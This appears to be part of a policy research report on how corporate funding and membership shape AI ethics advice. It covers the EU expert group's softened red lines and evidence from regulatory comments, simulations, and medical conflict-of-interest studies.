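The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to write ethics guidelines and then recommendations on policy and investment. The group was a government body whose members the Commission chose, and companies paid no dues to it. If companies softened its advice, they did so as members, which makes the group a test of how corporate membership can affect advice without sponsorship.

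Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher who accused companies of ethics washing, was one of the members. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 company members among the 52, along with 19 academics and ten people from civil society. Only four members were philosophers. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* reported that industry had 26 members, half the group, when trade associations were included. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022), which used a later total of 56 and a narrower definition of civil society, counted 26 business representatives, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. On all of these counts, industry was the largest bloc, and civil society had between about a ninth and a fifth of the seats.

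EUobserver also obtained internal documents showing that the Commission had first planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones. The European Trade Union Confederation got in only after one of its member unions gave up a place. Three members, by contrast, had links to the software company SAP. One was an employee, another ran DigitalEurope, a trade association that includes most big technology firms, and the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

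At least nine of the group's academics and civil society representatives, about a third, came from institutions with funding ties to big technology companies. The best-known was Luciano Floridi, whose Oxford laboratory had received money from Google and Microsoft. Andrea Renda held a Google-funded chair at the College of Europe. Both told EUobserver that the funding had not affected their work in the group. The Commission refused to release the members' declarations of independence, saying they contained personal data.

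These ties did not predict very well who would oppose the companies. Access Now, which also takes money from technology companies, pressed for regulation and red lines. Sabine Köszegi is a professor at the Technical University of Vienna, which is on EUobserver's list. She described members' anger when Google's representative proposed copying part of Google's own ethics guidelines into the group's text. The group refused. A company's tie to a whole university is a crude measure, though, because one professor may know nothing about a grant to another department.

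### How the red lines became concerns

Metzinger's account is the most detailed from inside the group. The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, to define red lines, or uses of AI that Europe should rule out. They held workshops and drew up a list that included autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that pose as human. Metzinger told EUobserver that after several meetings, Ala-Pietilä instructed him to remove any reference to "non-negotiable" uses. He said industry representatives had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving."

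Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* describes a leaked earlier draft by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose workshops the law firm took part in. That draft had a section called "Red Lines for the application of AI", with uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". In the published version, *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the section became "Critical concerns raised by AI". Members wrote that they "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raised concerns, and asked the public for its views.

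The group kept almost all the same subjects between the two drafts, but changed a list of prohibitions into a list of things to be careful about. It still listed identification without consent, covert AI, citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. It wrote that large-scale moral scoring by public authorities endangers citizens' freedom, especially if the authorities breach fundamental rights or have no clear purpose. For scoring in a single area of life, it asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. It said that autonomous weapons might sometimes reduce collateral damage, though it also supported the European Parliament's call for a binding legal position on them.

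Klöver and Fanta found neither the term "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" in the final guidelines of April 2019. The group wrote instead about concerns and about tensions between principles, which developers should weigh and document. The guidelines kept one trace of the original idea. According to Metzinger's slides, they accept that there can be situations with no ethically acceptable trade-off.

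It is less certain who caused the change. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, who was also in the group, told Klöver and Fanta that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DigitalEurope, had made sure the term disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment and did not respond to EUobserver's later questions. So two members, one from a university and one from a consumer group, independently blamed industry. Both had wanted stricter guidelines and lost, so they had reason to be angry but were also well placed to see how it happened. Industry was not entirely united, either, since a Zalando employee had helped write the red lines.

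Industry influence does not explain everything Metzinger disliked about the result. He and others had wanted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become conscious or improve themselves beyond human control. The group kept a short version in the December draft, noting that it had been "highly controversial", but by April only a footnote remained. According to Klöver and Fanta, Floridi and the computer scientist Virginia Dignum had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Floridi had company funding, but Dignum seems to have acted from conviction, since she and others later criticised the UN panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk.

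Two academics also threatened to leave, as the companies had, and it worked for them too because the Commission needed the group to stay together. But the Commission particularly needed the companies, because it wanted organisations to endorse the guidelines voluntarily once they were ready. A company's threat to leave therefore carried more weight than a philosopher's, without anyone having to pay for that influence.

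Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, supported Metzinger's criticism and was also disappointed with how the guidelines turned out. He is informed but not neutral, because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use.

Metzinger both criticised and praised the guidelines. In his slides, he calls them "strongly industry-dominated" and says the concrete recommendations lack "real normative substance", but he also considers the text much better than anything in China or the United States. In an op-ed that month, he called it "a compromise of which I am not proud" but still the best in the world on its subject, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. Both judgements can be right, because a group half made up of company people can write the most detailed guidelines available and still leave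 out the one thing its largest bloc opposes.

The group's work may have delayed regulation a little. Klöver and Fanta reported that in November 2018 the group suspended discussion of its second task, recommending how the EU should regulate AI, because members feared the ethics guidelines would be late. The suspension fits Metzinger's charge of ethics washing, although a tight deadline is also enough to explain it.

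Industry succeeded in softening the expert group's guidelines, but nobody had to follow them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* explains that they were voluntary and that the group turned them into a checklist developers could use to assess themselves. When the Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020, Metzinger and another ethicist from the group complained that it had failed to listen to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that used five of the group's seven principles. The resulting AI Act prohibits some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, so lawmakers restored part of what the group had taken out.

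### Comparing many documents at once

Case studies like these depend on which disputes became public. *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) instead covers 112 English-language documents on AI ethics from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Governments and international bodies wrote 54 of them, companies 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 32.

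Two researchers read each document separately and scored it on 25 topics, such as privacy, misinformation and unemployment. A topic got 0 if it was absent, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantial discussion. Breadth is the number of topics a document covers, and depth is its average score over all 25. They also recorded how many people had a say in writing each document and whether it discussed how any particular law applied to AI. They then met to settle their disagreements.

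| | Government | NGO | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 54 | 32 | 26 |
| Average breadth (of 25 topics) | 16.6 | 15.5 | 12 |
| Average depth (0 to 2) | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Discussed a specific law in detail | Over half | About a third | About a fifth |
| Average length in pages | 39 | 46 | 14 |

Companies drafted about three-quarters of their documents through a closed process, while about three-quarters of government documents came from a more open one. Companies, governments and NGOs agreed on the importance of several topics, including transparency, fairness, privacy and safety. Beyond these, companies tended to favour problems that seemed to have a technical fix, such as bias in algorithms. NGOs gave more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation.

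Ochigame would predict this pattern for companies writing on their own behalf, since technical fixes seldom threaten sales. But some of the gap may come from length, because a 14-page document has less room for 25 topics than a 46-page one. The depth measure also partly repeats the breadth measure, since every absent topic counts as zero. When Schiff and colleagues left out the absent topics, the three sectors scored about the same on depth, at roughly 1.5 to 1.6. Companies covered fewer topics, but about as thoroughly as the other two sectors did. They may also see the remaining topics as the responsibility of other organizations. A company that sells software to banks has less reason than a government to write about unemployment.

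The study by Schiff and colleagues compares types of author, not types of funder, so it can't show what sponsorship does to a forum. It sorted each document by the organisation that wrote it, or by the first author if there were several. By this method the EU guidelines count as a government document, even though half of their writers came from industry. A paper by PAI would count as an NGO document, although companies supply most of PAI's income. The categories therefore hide the mixing of sectors that makes AI forums controversial.

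The published averages could look normal whether company-funded forums write exactly as companies do or corporate funding makes no difference. Suppose that a fifth of the NGO documents came from company-funded forums and, like company documents, covered 12 topics on average. The other NGO documents would then need to average about 16.4 topics to produce the overall NGO average of 15.5. That is close to the government average of 16.6, so it would not look unusual.

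PAI's report on risk assessment would probably have done well on these measures. Dozens of organisations contributed to it, and it dealt with a particular bill and with court rulings on risk scores. Schiff and colleagues would probably have left it out of their collection, though, because they excluded documents on a single application of AI. Their measures would not have distinguished that report from PAI's work on facial recognition, since a document can discuss a technology at length and cite the relevant laws without saying whether anyone should use it.

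## Whether money changes the advice or picks advisers who already agree

A forum's advice can suit its sponsors on every subject and still be sincere. The advice would read the same whether the sponsors had changed the members' minds (the influence effect) or funded members who already agreed with them (the selection effect).

In an invented example, a government asks whether AI developers should face binding rules. Of the 40 groups that comment, 20 favor binding rules and 20 favor voluntary ones. A company that prefers voluntary rules could tilt the result in several ways.

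| What the company does | For binding rules | For voluntary rules | Share for voluntary rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Funds 20 silent groups that already favour voluntary rules, and they comment | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Funds 7 groups that favour binding rules, and they switch sides | 13 | 27 | 68% |
| Funds 10 groups that favour binding rules, and they stay quiet | 10 | 20 | 67% |

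Officials see about two-thirds support for voluntary rules whichever way the company spends its money. The number of comments varies, but officials don't know how many groups would have written without the grants.

Officials would still benefit from knowing what the funding did. Suppose they learn which groups the company funded and ignore those groups' comments. If the company funded allies who would otherwise have stayed silent, the count returns to 20 against 20, which is accurate. If it got seven groups to switch sides, the count is 13 against 20, and voluntary rules still look more popular than they are. If it paid groups to stay silent, there are no funded comments to ignore, so the count doesn't change.

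To tell whether money changes the advice or picks advisers who already agree, researchers need to know what the same groups said, or would have said, without the money. Nobody has published such data on AI forums, but some exists on other subjects.

### Grants and comments on US federal rules

Before making a rule, a US federal agency must normally publish a proposal, accept public comments on it and consider them. With the final rule, it publishes its reasons and discusses the comments. This leaves a long public record of what companies and nonprofits told the government about the same proposals.

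In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments on proposed rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants over $5,000 from the charitable foundations of large US companies. The sample had 892 companies that commented at least once and about 11,000 nonprofits that both commented and received a corporate grant. The period ended in the year PAI was founded, so the rules were mostly about subjects like pollution, aircraft, medicines and banks.

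In any one year, a given company and a given nonprofit had, on average, a 0.175% chance of commenting on the same rule. If the company's foundation had given the nonprofit a grant that year or the year before, the chance was 1.167 percentage points higher, an increase nearly seven times the average. This raw comparison doesn't prove much, because a drug company's foundation tends to give to health charities, and both will comment on health rules whether or not money passes between them.

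Bertrand and colleagues dealt with this by using firm-grantee fixed effects, which compare each pair only with itself. If a drug company and a health charity usually comment on the same rule in one year out of five, the method tests whether they do so more often just after a grant. Anything permanent about the pair, such as a shared interest in medicines, drops out of the comparison. A recent grant was associated with a 0.133-point increase in the chance of commenting on the same rule, which is 76% of the average chance. The increase was 46% in the strictest test, which also controlled for years when a company or a nonprofit was unusually active in general.

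Almost nine-tenths of the raw association disappeared once each pair was compared only with itself over time. Most of that drop probably reflects companies giving to groups in their own field, a broad and often harmless kind of selection. But fixed effects also remove any steady influence along with the shared interests, because a charity that gets money from the same company every year has no year without a grant to compare. Annual contributions like those PAI receives fall into this category.

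About one in ten of the average company's comments had a matching comment from a nonprofit the company had recently funded. The companies gave an estimated $251 million a year to nonprofits that commented on the same rules, equal to about 47% of what they spent lobbying the agencies in the sample.

### What the grantees wrote

A grant could help a nonprofit to comment without changing what it says, so Bertrand and colleagues also compared the texts. Their software scored how similar two comments were by the words they used, giving more weight to words that appear in few other comments. When a company had recently given a nonprofit a grant, their comments were more similar than that pair's comments usually were, by 6.1% of a standard deviation.

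This is a small change. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. It is also statistically weak, significant only at the 10% level, the loosest conventional threshold. Among comments to the same agency by similar companies and similar nonprofits, the difference was 3.2%, again significant only at that level.

Similar words don't always mean similar opinions. Two comments on a mortgage rule will both mention down payments, whether or not the writers like the rule. Bertrand and colleagues therefore scored how negative each comment was, using a list of negative words developed for financial documents. They found no consistent effect of grants on how close the donor's and grantee's scores were, and concluded that grantees were not generally borrowing their donors' vocabulary to argue against them. That seems right, but if grants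 often turned critics into supporters, the scores would probably have converged. Because a word list is a crude measure of opinion, this is only mild evidence against a large influence effect.

One of their examples shows how hard it is to interpret even a close match. Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. In 2011 both objected to a proposed rule that would make lenders keep 5% of the risk on all but the safest mortgages, warning that it would shut some people out of borrowing. But a group that helps poor families to buy homes had an obvious reason to oppose a rule that favoured loans with 20% down payments. Greenlining's chief executive, Debra Gore-Mann, denied in Chicago Booth's *Lobbying's Secret Frontier* that funding had ever influenced its advocacy. She said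 that when banks' comments resemble its recommendations, this is evidence that its advocacy works. The charity may therefore have influenced the bank, and a similarity score can't rule this out because it is the same whichever side copied the other.

### What regulators did with the comments

The agencies also seem to have paid more attention to companies whose grantees commented. When at least one recent grantee had commented on the same rule, the agency's published discussion was closer to the company's comment by 16% of a standard deviation. Bertrand and colleagues compared companies that had commented on the same rule, so the subject of the rule can't explain the difference. In agencies that usually name commenters, the discussion also mentioned the company 33% more often. Neither result changed when they accounted for how much the company had spent on lobbying the agency.

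This does not show that the company got the rule it wanted. The comparison covered the agency's discussion of the rule, not the legal text, and an agency can repeat an argument at length to reject it. A company that mobilises its grantees over a rule probably also writes a more careful comment itself, which would attract the agency's attention anyway.

Still, this is perhaps the closest thing to a test of Ochigame's claim that charities lend companies credibility. Geoff Lorenz, a political scientist, found something similar in Congress, according to Chicago Booth. He studied the positions of 13,000 organisations on 4,700 bills and found that the best predictor of whether a committee took up a bill was the variety of interests supporting it, not the number of supporters or the money spent on lobbying. If officials treat variety as a sign of broad support, a company has reason to want charities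 on its side, whether it changes their views or chooses ones that already agree.

### Comments for sale, or comments a grant made possible

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations for their results. Under "comments-for-sale", nonprofits change what they tell regulators in exchange for money (the influence effect). Under "comments facilitation", a company finds a nonprofit that already agrees with it on an upcoming rule and pays for the staff time to submit comments (the selection effect).

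The timing of the grants could suggest that companies buy comments. Grants in the year before a comment strongly predicted that donor and grantee would comment on the same rule. Grants in the same year predicted it only weakly, and in the strictest test, grants in the year after did not predict it at all. The results are therefore unlikely to come from companies and charities gradually growing closer over several years, and there is no sign that companies usually rewarded charities with grants after they commented.

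But the grant would come before the comment under the facilitation view too. Large companies employ specialists in Washington who monitor the agencies every day. They could see a rule coming, and a competent government affairs office would arrange a well-timed grant to an ally.

The text comparison is harder to explain by facilitation, because the same company and charity wrote more similar comments after a grant than at other times. Facilitation would require companies to give just when an issue arises on which they and the charity agree unusually closely. Bertrand and colleagues accept that this is possible and leave readers to judge how likely it is. Another possible explanation is that a charity with a new grant hires a lawyer or an analyst, and its comment then reads more like a company's. The researchers adjusted for each organisation's usual style, but that would not remove a change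 in style that came with the money.

Individual cases support both explanations. In some of the soda and utility cases, a charity changed its position soon after a grant. A leaked 1994 budget from the Mobil Foundation, the oil company's charitable arm, states what Mobil expected to gain from each grant. It recommended $15,000 for a marine research station in Bermuda, where one scientist's findings were "generally quite supportive of oil industry activities", so Mobil was paying for someone who already agreed. It also recommended $35,000 for the National Safety Council and noted that in 1989 Mobil had succeeded in getting the council's board to oppose mandates for alternative fuels until studies showed a lower risk of harm. A Mobil employee sat on that board, so the company may have relied on its seat as much as its money.

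It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI forums. Research and policy organisations, the nonprofits most like a forum, commented more than other nonprofits. Grants seemed to affect them less, though that result was barely significant. But the link between grants and comments was stronger on contested rules and in industries that a few companies dominate, as is the case in frontier AI.

Grants mislead officials who don't know about them, even when the money only helps groups say what they already believe. In the invented example, the 20 previously silent groups believed what they wrote, but the government still overestimated support for voluntary rules.

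### How selection can bias a whole field

Selection can have severe effects even when nobody lies or gives in to pressure, as Holman and Bruner (2017) show for medical research. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* begins with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. These often set off heart attacks, so many doctors assumed that suppressing them would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard was cautious, and his colleagues tested whether patients on the drugs survived, which takes years. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which takes days or weeks.

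Drug companies funded the researchers Morganroth and Winkle. When Winkle found signs that the drugs had deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept the methods he had used before he received industry money. He published a lot and chaired a conference on how the US drug regulator should evaluate these drugs. His measure became the standard, and even researchers without industry funding used it. A large trial reported in 1989 that the drugs raised the risk of death, and estimates of the deaths they caused run to tens of thousands or more.

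Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that this could happen without any corruption. It works as follows:

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Patients really do better without the drug, with a success rate of 50% against 45%.
2. Each scientist has a slightly different method, so the drug looks better in some laboratories than in others.
3. In each round, scientists test whichever option they believe is better, share the results and update their beliefs by the rules of probability.
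4. Now and then a scientist leaves. The newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist, and is more likely to copy one who runs many trials.
5. A company pays for extra trials by any scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin.

The money lets some scientists run more trials, but it doesn't change what any of them believes or chooses to test. A scientist who runs 75 trials a round and gets funding for another 100 is more than twice as likely to be copied by a newcomer as a colleague who runs 75 without funding. Over time, more scientists use methods that make the drug look good, and the group becomes much less likely to agree on the right answer. The company can do this only if the scientists' methods differ to begin with, because it works by selecting which of them to fund.

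Holman and Bruner also added a public funder that rewards the most productive scientists, which made the bias worse. Scientists with industry money ran more trials, so they qualified for public money too. The public funder helped only if it ignored the trials that industry had paid for. Something similar could happen with AI charities. If a company's grants let a think tank publish twice as many reports, a foundation that looks for active, well-known groups might fund the same think tank without knowing it was reinforcing the company's choice.

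Other philosophers have tested the simulation's assumptions. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no company could know in advance which scientists' methods would favour its product. In their version, the company has to learn this by funding scientists and seeing what they report. The company still pulled the group away from the truth, most easily when the scientists' methods varied widely. Adding a funder that chose scientists at random offset much of this effect. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated companies that steer researchers towards uninformative experiments or publish only misleading results, and concluded that both were plausible threats.

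Simulations like these can't show how often selection happens. As The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out, they are good at providing counterexamples, in this case to the idea that industry money corrupts science only by corrupting researchers. They also fit medicine better than policy advice. A trial can test whether a drug saves lives, but it couldn't settle a disagreement about banning facial recognition between two honest charities that value privacy differently. Still, selection can occur in AI policy because it needs only a range of views and a system that rewards output.

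### Industry ties in social media research

Social media research is closer to AI forums, and some of the same companies fund it. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. The researchers searched public records for authors who had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or collaborated with their employees. A paper counted as having industry ties if any of its authors had such a connection within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years.

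The researchers found ties of this kind for 49% of the papers, but a reader could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one or more ties. The definition is broad, since writing a paper with a Meta employee counts even if no money changed hands. But public records also miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, the public sources had picked up only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

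Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to a company, and a tenth of them all accounted for 79% of the years of funding and collaboration. Papers with ties also got roughly twice as much attention, counting citations, news coverage and mentions in policy documents. This could happen if companies selected researchers and made them more prominent, or if they approached people who were already famous. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the ties or the prominence came first.

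To examine research agendas, they sorted the papers into five groups according to which earlier works they cited. If ties were unrelated to topic, roughly half the papers in each group would have had them. This held for mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. Ties were more common than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and much rarer in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to trace harm to the platforms themselves. There were also nearly twice as many papers on sharing misinformation as on platform dynamics. An earlier paper with the same first author, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), warned that companies restrict the data that outsiders need to study them.

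This supports the claim that company ties are associated with a different mix of questions. PAI similarly recommended little or nothing about facial recognition and the market power of its founders. But the companies may have drawn scientists away from studying platforms, or they may have supported scientists who already preferred to study users. The researchers say they can't tell which happened. The difference may also come from academic training. Papers on platform dynamics tended to use terms about network structure, so their authors may come from more mathematical fields that have less contact with the companies' grant programmes.

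The study compared topics rather than conclusions, so it doesn't show that authors with corporate ties reached friendlier findings on the same question. It also discloses its authors' own links, including money and computing credits that Microsoft gave to a research centre two of them belong to.

### Who chooses the questions

The agenda effect can combine with either of the others, because a funder can persuade a group to change its subject or pick a group already working on a convenient one. The Abdallas described how the tobacco industry funded good science on other subjects. *Diversion Research*, an economics paper by Bramoullé, Figuières and Preti, reports that the industry paid for more than 1,900 such projects between 1954 and 1998, at a cost of $355 million, including work on the role of heredity in cancer. They argue from a formal model that an industry can gain a lot by steering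 the scientific agenda even when the research is unbiased, and that the public loses a lot. In *Industrial Distraction* (2025), Freeborn and O'Connor similarly describe accurate and often high-quality research that still misleads people about what causes a problem.

There is less evidence on how funding affects the topics of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers funded by large technology companies had more impact than other AI papers, were more insular in their citations and relied more on recent work. That fits the idea that funded researchers become more prominent, but the study examined citations, not the choice of subject.

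The most direct testimony comes from charities and public bodies that worked on AI projects. *Come to us first* (Lin, Karusala and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 16 people involved in 14 projects that applied AI to problems such as public health and farming. Funders largely decided which problems the projects addressed and what kind of solution they tried. One interviewee's organisation sent several ideas to a technology company offering a grant. The company chose a model for analysing policy documents, though the organisation had a different priority. The support lasted three months and the team published a paper, but nobody ever used the model. Another interviewee said a funder's enthusiasm could shape a humanitarian data platform until "we end up building this platform for the funder".

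In the first case, the organisation had proposed all the ideas itself, so it could truthfully call the project its own. The company's preference determined which idea went ahead, but it didn't change anyone's opinion. A company could shape a forum's agenda in the same way by choosing among its proposals. The interviews are limited evidence about forums because these groups were building tools, not writing recommendations. Only 14 of the 50 organisations that Lin and colleagues approached replied, and the study had no comparison group of projects without outside funding. Some of the funders were governments, so the effect isn't limited to companies.

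### What data on AI forums would separate the effects

A researcher could repeat *Hall of Mirrors* for AI by matching grants to the public comments that US agencies have requested on AI. The tax records that *Hall of Mirrors* used show grants from company foundations, but not gifts that companies make directly. PAI names its donors without saying how much each gave.

There would also be too few comments. Detecting a difference of 6% of a standard deviation with 80% probability takes roughly 4,200 comments from funded groups and 4,200 from unfunded ones. PAI has far fewer partners than that, so a statistical comparison of forum members would probably miss the effect unless it is much larger for AI groups than the average for US nonprofits.

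Detailed records of a few forums would be more useful. Each effect should leave different traces in them:

| Record | Influence effect | Selection effect | Agenda effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's position on one question before and after a grant | Moves towards the funder's | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| How much the group publishes | Need not change | Rises | Rises on the funded subject, may fall on others |
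| What happens when the grant ends | Position may move back | Same position, fewer publications | Neglected subjects may return |
| The funder's notes on why it chose the group | Hope of changing its view | Approval of the view it already holds | Interest in a particular subject |

Before-and-after comparisons work best when funding starts or stops for reasons unrelated to the advice. If a company closed its whole grants programme to cut costs, its grantees would lose their funding whatever they had said. If several of them then became more critical of the company, that would be good evidence that the money had influenced their advice. Groups that narrowly missed out on grants would also make a fair comparison with the winners, because they were similar and wanted the money too. Funders would have to release their lists of rejected applicants.

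The most useful record for studying the agenda effect is a list of the subjects a forum considered and dropped. Terah Lyons said that PAI assessed each topic to see where it could have the most impact, so some of its assessments may survive. If they showed that PAI's staff had proposed minimum requirements for police use of facial recognition and companies had objected, that would support the view that the companies' presence kept the subject off the agenda. Notes of the discussion might also show whether anyone mentioned funding. If instead the ACLU and other supporters of a ban had objected because they didn't want to endorse conditions, PAI's silence would have little to do with its sponsors.

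## What studies of health and environmental groups found

For decades, medical researchers have sorted clinical trials by funder and compared the results, which nobody has yet done for AI forums. They can do this because most trial reports state who paid for the trial, and trials in the same area are often similar enough to pool, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Other researchers have tried the same with treatment guidelines, patient charities, reviews of tobacco research and university energy centres. These are closer to what an AI forum produces, but the samples are smaller and the comparisons rougher.

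### Drug trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review published by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored trials of drugs and medical devices with other trials, more than 8,000 trials in total. Sponsored trials were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to end with a favourable conclusion. The 95% confidence intervals, roughly the ranges of values that fit the data, were 1.17 to 1.37 and 1.19 to 1.51. The review found no clear difference in harms, but only four papers had looked at them, and the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is too wide to rule out a large difference in either direction.

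Some of this gap could arise without bias, because companies mostly run large trials of drugs that have already done well in small ones, so their trials should succeed more often. Sponsored trials did as well as others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got the drug. Sloppy methods therefore don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues concluded that sponsorship creates a bias these checks miss.

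The finding most relevant to AI forums is that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98, across the six papers that examined this). A drug's real merits can explain good results, but not a conclusion that goes beyond them. AI forums rarely produce data of their own, so nearly everything they publish is a conclusion from other people's evidence.

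Trials that companies fund together with others favour the company somewhat less often than trials funded by industry alone. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covered 409 trials with industry money. Of those funded only by industry, 92% favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those that also had other funders. The other funders may have restrained the company, or they may prefer to back trials whose outcome is less certain.

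Studies have not found an effect of sponsorship in every field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that five of 11 studies of surgical trials found a link between sponsorship and positive results. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of infant formula additives and found no significant link between funding and conclusions.

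The infant formula trials do not rule out a link between industry sponsorship and positive conclusions. Of the 40 industry-sponsored trials, 32 (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 (64%) with a declared non-industry funder. The ratio is 1.26, almost exactly what Lundh and colleagues found for drugs and devices. With only 11 trials in the non-industry group, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

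### Guidelines and advisory committees

Treatment guidelines and advisory committee reports are the closest medical match to a forum's advice, because in both a group reads the evidence and recommends something. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) covers 21 studies of these documents and two looser kinds, opinion pieces and narrative reviews (summaries of research without a systematic search). It compares documents whose authors or funders had financial ties to drug or device companies with documents that had none. A relative risk above 1 means documents with ties recommended the product more often.

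| Type of document | Documents pooled | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 86 | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 629 | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 284 | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Narrative reviews | 457 | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four together | 1,456 | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

All the estimates point the same way, but every interval for a single type of document includes 1, the value for no effect. Only the combined figure excludes it, and Nejstgaard and colleagues added that analysis after they had planned the others. They rated 20 of the 21 studies as inadequate in quality. The most common problem was that the documents differed in more than their authors' finances, for example in the drugs or patients they covered. In *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, specialists who often warn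 about conflicts of interest wrote that the extent to which these conflicts influence recommendations "remains uncertain".

The effect on guidelines is modest in absolute terms. Nejstgaard and colleagues calculated that reading about nine guidelines with financial ties, instead of nine without, would yield one extra favourable recommendation on average. That implies that about 53% of guidelines with ties recommended the product, compared with about 42% of those without. Researchers would need roughly 320 guidelines in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, and the review had 86 in all. Sponsorship could therefore have an effect of this size on AI forums' recommendations without anyone noticing. The apparent pattern in PAI's advice rests on only five subjects.

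Votes give a more precise estimate because there are so many of them. Across 17,816 votes on US advisory committees and similar bodies, members with financial ties were 1.14 times as likely to vote for approving a product (1.07 to 1.21). Members with ties may also know the product better or treat the patients who need it, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of money. Whether people with ties were a majority or a minority of the group made no detectable difference, although there was little data on this. If that held for AI forums, limiting companies to half the seats would reduce their influence less than it appears to.

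Nejstgaard and colleagues found one study of an interest other than company money. Among 12 guidelines on breast cancer screening, those with a radiologist among the authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine screening (ratio 2.10, interval 0.92 to 4.77). This evidence is weak, but it is consistent with distrust of any adviser who has an interest in the outcome. Radiologists also earn money from screening, so their interest isn't purely professional.

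A few comparisons involve committees that wrote guidelines on the same condition. For both cholesterol and hepatitis C, one committee included people with industry ties, and at least one of its chairs had taken industry money. A separate committee without commercial conflicts made more conservative recommendations and chose cheaper first treatments, ProPublica reported. Two pairs of committees are too few to rule out other differences between their members as the cause.

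A small group of researchers produced much of this evidence. Lisa Bero helped write both reviews and a well-known tobacco study, and has argued in print that sponsored patient groups should gradually stop taking industry money. She and her co-authors published their methods, and she did not help assess her own study that was included in the guideline review. Still, readers who examine the interests behind forum advice should also examine those behind research on conflicts of interest.

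### Patient groups and the opioid guideline

Patient charities resemble the civil society members of an AI forum more than guideline authors do. They speak for the people a policy affects, and many take money from the companies it would affect. Fabbri, Parker and colleagues (2020), in *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations*, reviewed 26 studies and found that 20% to 83% of groups, depending on the sample, took money from the drug or device industry. In 2022 one umbrella body, the International Alliance of Patients' Organizations, got 98% of its funding from industry, and another, the European Patients Forum, got two-thirds, according to *Commercial influences on patient and public involvement*. For comparison, about 80% of PAI's funding in 2024 was corporate.

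Only four of the 26 studies examined whether a group's funding was associated with its positions, and Fabbri and colleagues rated this evidence as very low in quality. In a survey of European patient and consumer groups, all six with industry money supported a larger role for drug companies in informing patients, and none of the five without it did. The same groups barely differed on two related questions. One of the six funded groups and one of the five unfunded groups supported broadcast advertising of drugs. Two of the six funded groups would let awareness campaigns name brands, as would one of the five unfunded groups.

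A charity can serve a sponsor by leaving out information as well as by taking its side. Another study used a list of 17 points to check how fully 16 advocacy groups described the possible harms of breast cancer screening on their websites. Groups without industry money covered 10 points on average, compared with 3.7 for groups with it. With so few groups, the difference was not statistically significant.

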